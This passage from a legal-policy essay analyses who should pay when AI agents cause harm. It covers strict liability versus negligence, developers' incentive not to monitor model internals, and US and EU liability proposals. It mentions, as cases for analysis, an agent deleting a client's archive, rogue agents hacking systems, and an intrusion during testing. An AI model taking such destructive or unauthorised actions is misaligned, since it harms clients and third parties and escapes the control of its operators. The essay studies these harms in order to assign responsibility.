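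Some members of the Singapore group objected that strict liability treats a developer that invested in testing the same as one that didn't. The same rule applies to both, but a careless developer whose model destroyed data ten times as often would pay $4 million a year instead of $400,000. A better objection is that users might take less care if somebody else always paid. A court could address that by reducing careless users' compensation, as courts already do under comparative fault, without reducing the client's.

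The group also worried that open-ended liability would keep companies out of some markets. A service that would lose money if it paid half a cent per job for the damage it causes may not be worth having. But an agent can cause losses far larger than its price, and a small company can't safely promise to cover them all. Members therefore discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping the amount, or covering only people within one or two steps of the agent. A cap well above $100,000 would protect the client and still let the firm buy insurance.

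Calo thinks negligence law can also push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. That is true of precautions that a court can recognise, but negligence law does nothing about the harm that remains after a company has taken them.

### Open-weight models

A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer may also earn nothing from the jobs that go wrong, in which case it can't spread the cost of the harm across them.

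In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute would still hold the developer strictly liable for five years after release, but only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm. Its main argument is that liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. This is persuasive for a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, because the decision to release it matters most and nobody can reverse a release.

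That argument is much less persuasive for a lost archive. The software firm chose the downloaded model, runs it on its own computers and charges for each migration. For ordinary losses, strict liability would make more sense for the firm than for the model's creator, because the firm can monitor the agent and include the cost of losses in its price.

### Treating human and AI contributions as equivalent

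In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that courts should sometimes stop trying to separate what people did from what the AI did. An agent and its user adapt to each other until nobody can reliably say where a particular step came from. If reasonable record-keeping can't trace it, they propose that the law treat human and AI contributions as equivalent when it assigns rights and responsibilities. They do not mean that an AI has the moral standing of a person.

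A court following this approach in the running case would ask who was best placed to manage the risk beforehand, rather than whether the deletion originated in the technician's messages, the firm's instructions or the model. Mukherjee and Chang suggest strict liability for developers in high-impact fields, with wider liability for the organisations that deploy their systems. For common but smaller harms, they suggest compensation funds like the American vaccine-injury programme, which pays people without requiring them to prove fault. A levy of half a cent per file job would cover the $400,000 of losses in the example above.

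The proposal would spare the client an expensive argument about causes. But calling the contributions equivalent doesn't identify who should pay. The proposal's answer comes from the separate idea that responsibility should follow control, which a court could adopt without treating the contributions as equivalent. Replays can also separate the contributions in some cases.

Mukherjee and Chang would also reduce the liability of companies that can show good testing, monitoring and oversight. In the changed case, all the companies could show this, so the client might again receive little or nothing. Only the compensation fund would clearly compensate the client.

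### The incentive not to look

Negligence depends partly on what a developer knew. A developer that measures its model's internal states may find signs of a danger it can't fully remove, and a claimant's lawyer can later show a jury the records of those findings. A developer that never looked has no such records and can truthfully say it didn't know.

An invented example shows how the rules affect this choice. A hidden flaw causes outsiders $2 million of losses a year. Measuring the model's states and acting on the results costs $300,000 and halves those losses. When ignorance is a valid excuse, victims recover 10% of their losses from a developer that didn't look. If the developer did look, its records help victims recover 40% of the remaining losses. Under constructive knowledge, courts treat a company as knowing what a careful company would have found, and victims recover 60% from a developer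 that didn't look. A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it follows specified good practice.

| Rule | Developer's annual cost if it doesn't look | Developer's annual cost if it looks and acts |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with ignorance as an excuse | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| The same, with a safe harbour for developers that look and act | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Negligence with constructive knowledge | $1,200,000 | $700,000 |
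| Constructive knowledge with a safe harbour | $1,200,000 | $300,000 |
| Strict liability | $2,000,000 | $1,300,000 |

Looking costs $300,000 and prevents $1 million of losses, so it is worthwhile for society under every rule. But when ignorance is an excuse, looking makes the developer worse off, even with a safe harbour.

Developers respond to other incentives besides liability. Anthropic, which also wants safer models and a good reputation, publishes some of its emotion-probe results even though claimants could use them. A developer with less interest in this research, or less money, might follow its lawyers' advice not to run the probes.

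### Remedies for deliberate ignorance

Constructive knowledge works best where everybody agrees on what a careful company would check, such as how a file-moving agent handles an impossible job. It would be harder to say that every developer should measure desperation, because nobody has shown how well desperation readings predict deletions in ordinary use. The 60% in the table is therefore optimistic for emotion probes.

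A legislature or regulator could avoid this argument by imposing a duty to monitor and stating what it covers. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that US senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer that had never monitored its systems would have little proof to offer. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a closely related plan. If a duty covered only *known* risks, companies would have a reason not to look for others.

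Safe harbours reduce the legal risk of monitoring an AI's internal states, but a developer could collect readings, do nothing about them and still claim protection. Protection should therefore depend on what the developer did after an alarm. Omri Rachum-Twaig's *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020) instead proposes that courts presume negligence when a company fails to carry out specified duties, such as monitoring and fixing its system. This would discourage companies from staying ignorant of problems, without guaranteeing immunity to every company that completes a checklist.

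Companies may also fear that fixing a model will look like an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 already stops claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, although they can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Courts have generally applied the rule to the repair and not to the investigation that led to it. If a developer probed its model after losing the client's archive and then retrained it, the developer could probably keep evidence of the retraining from the jury, but not the probe results.

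Keeping repairs out of evidence may also be less necessary in strict liability cases. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version of the rule to them. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unimproved, because that would invite more lawsuits. The same is true of a developer whose model runs millions of jobs.

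Strict liability gives developers the strongest incentive to find problems early, because they must pay regardless of what they knew. But a developer might still prefer not to keep records, since they could help the client prove that the model caused the loss, or support punitive damages if they showed that the developer had ignored a warning. Strict liability would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep logs.

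### Where US lawmakers stand

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If Weil is right, the threat of lawsuits can't provide that guarantee unless Congress changes the law.

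Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Accounts of the bill's liability standard differ. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned to cover reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users, while Stanciuc describes liability for developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, but neither version would help the client, because nobody was careless and the agent didn't hack anyone.

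At a hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm told senators that the common law was flexible enough to apply to AI, but also urged them to adopt strict liability for developers. Roll Call reports that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China.

A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care for developers, aimed at catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, the override could remove California's ban on blaming the machine without giving the client anything in return.

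The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, comes closer to helping. It would apply product-liability law to AI systems and let private people sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that developers would be strictly liable for defective products even if they had taken "all possible care". But the client would still have to show that the model was defective, and a court might not consider a model defective if it fails so rarely.

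Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, has made the proposal that best fits the changed case. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The client is a third party, and the developer's careful testing would no longer protect it from liability.

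### Europe's argument over a withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's behaviour. It would still have required fault, so reviving it unchanged would not help the client in the changed case. The EU's new product-liability rules might help the client, because they require a defect but not carelessness.

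In October 2026, the centrist parties in the European Parliament that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full set of rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said the Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

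Kokalari and Virkkunen may be right about prevention. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and to fine them. But a fine doesn't go to the person whose archive the agent deleted, so the AI Act can't replace a right to compensation.

The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that also covers testing and development. Such an act could apply to accidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test.
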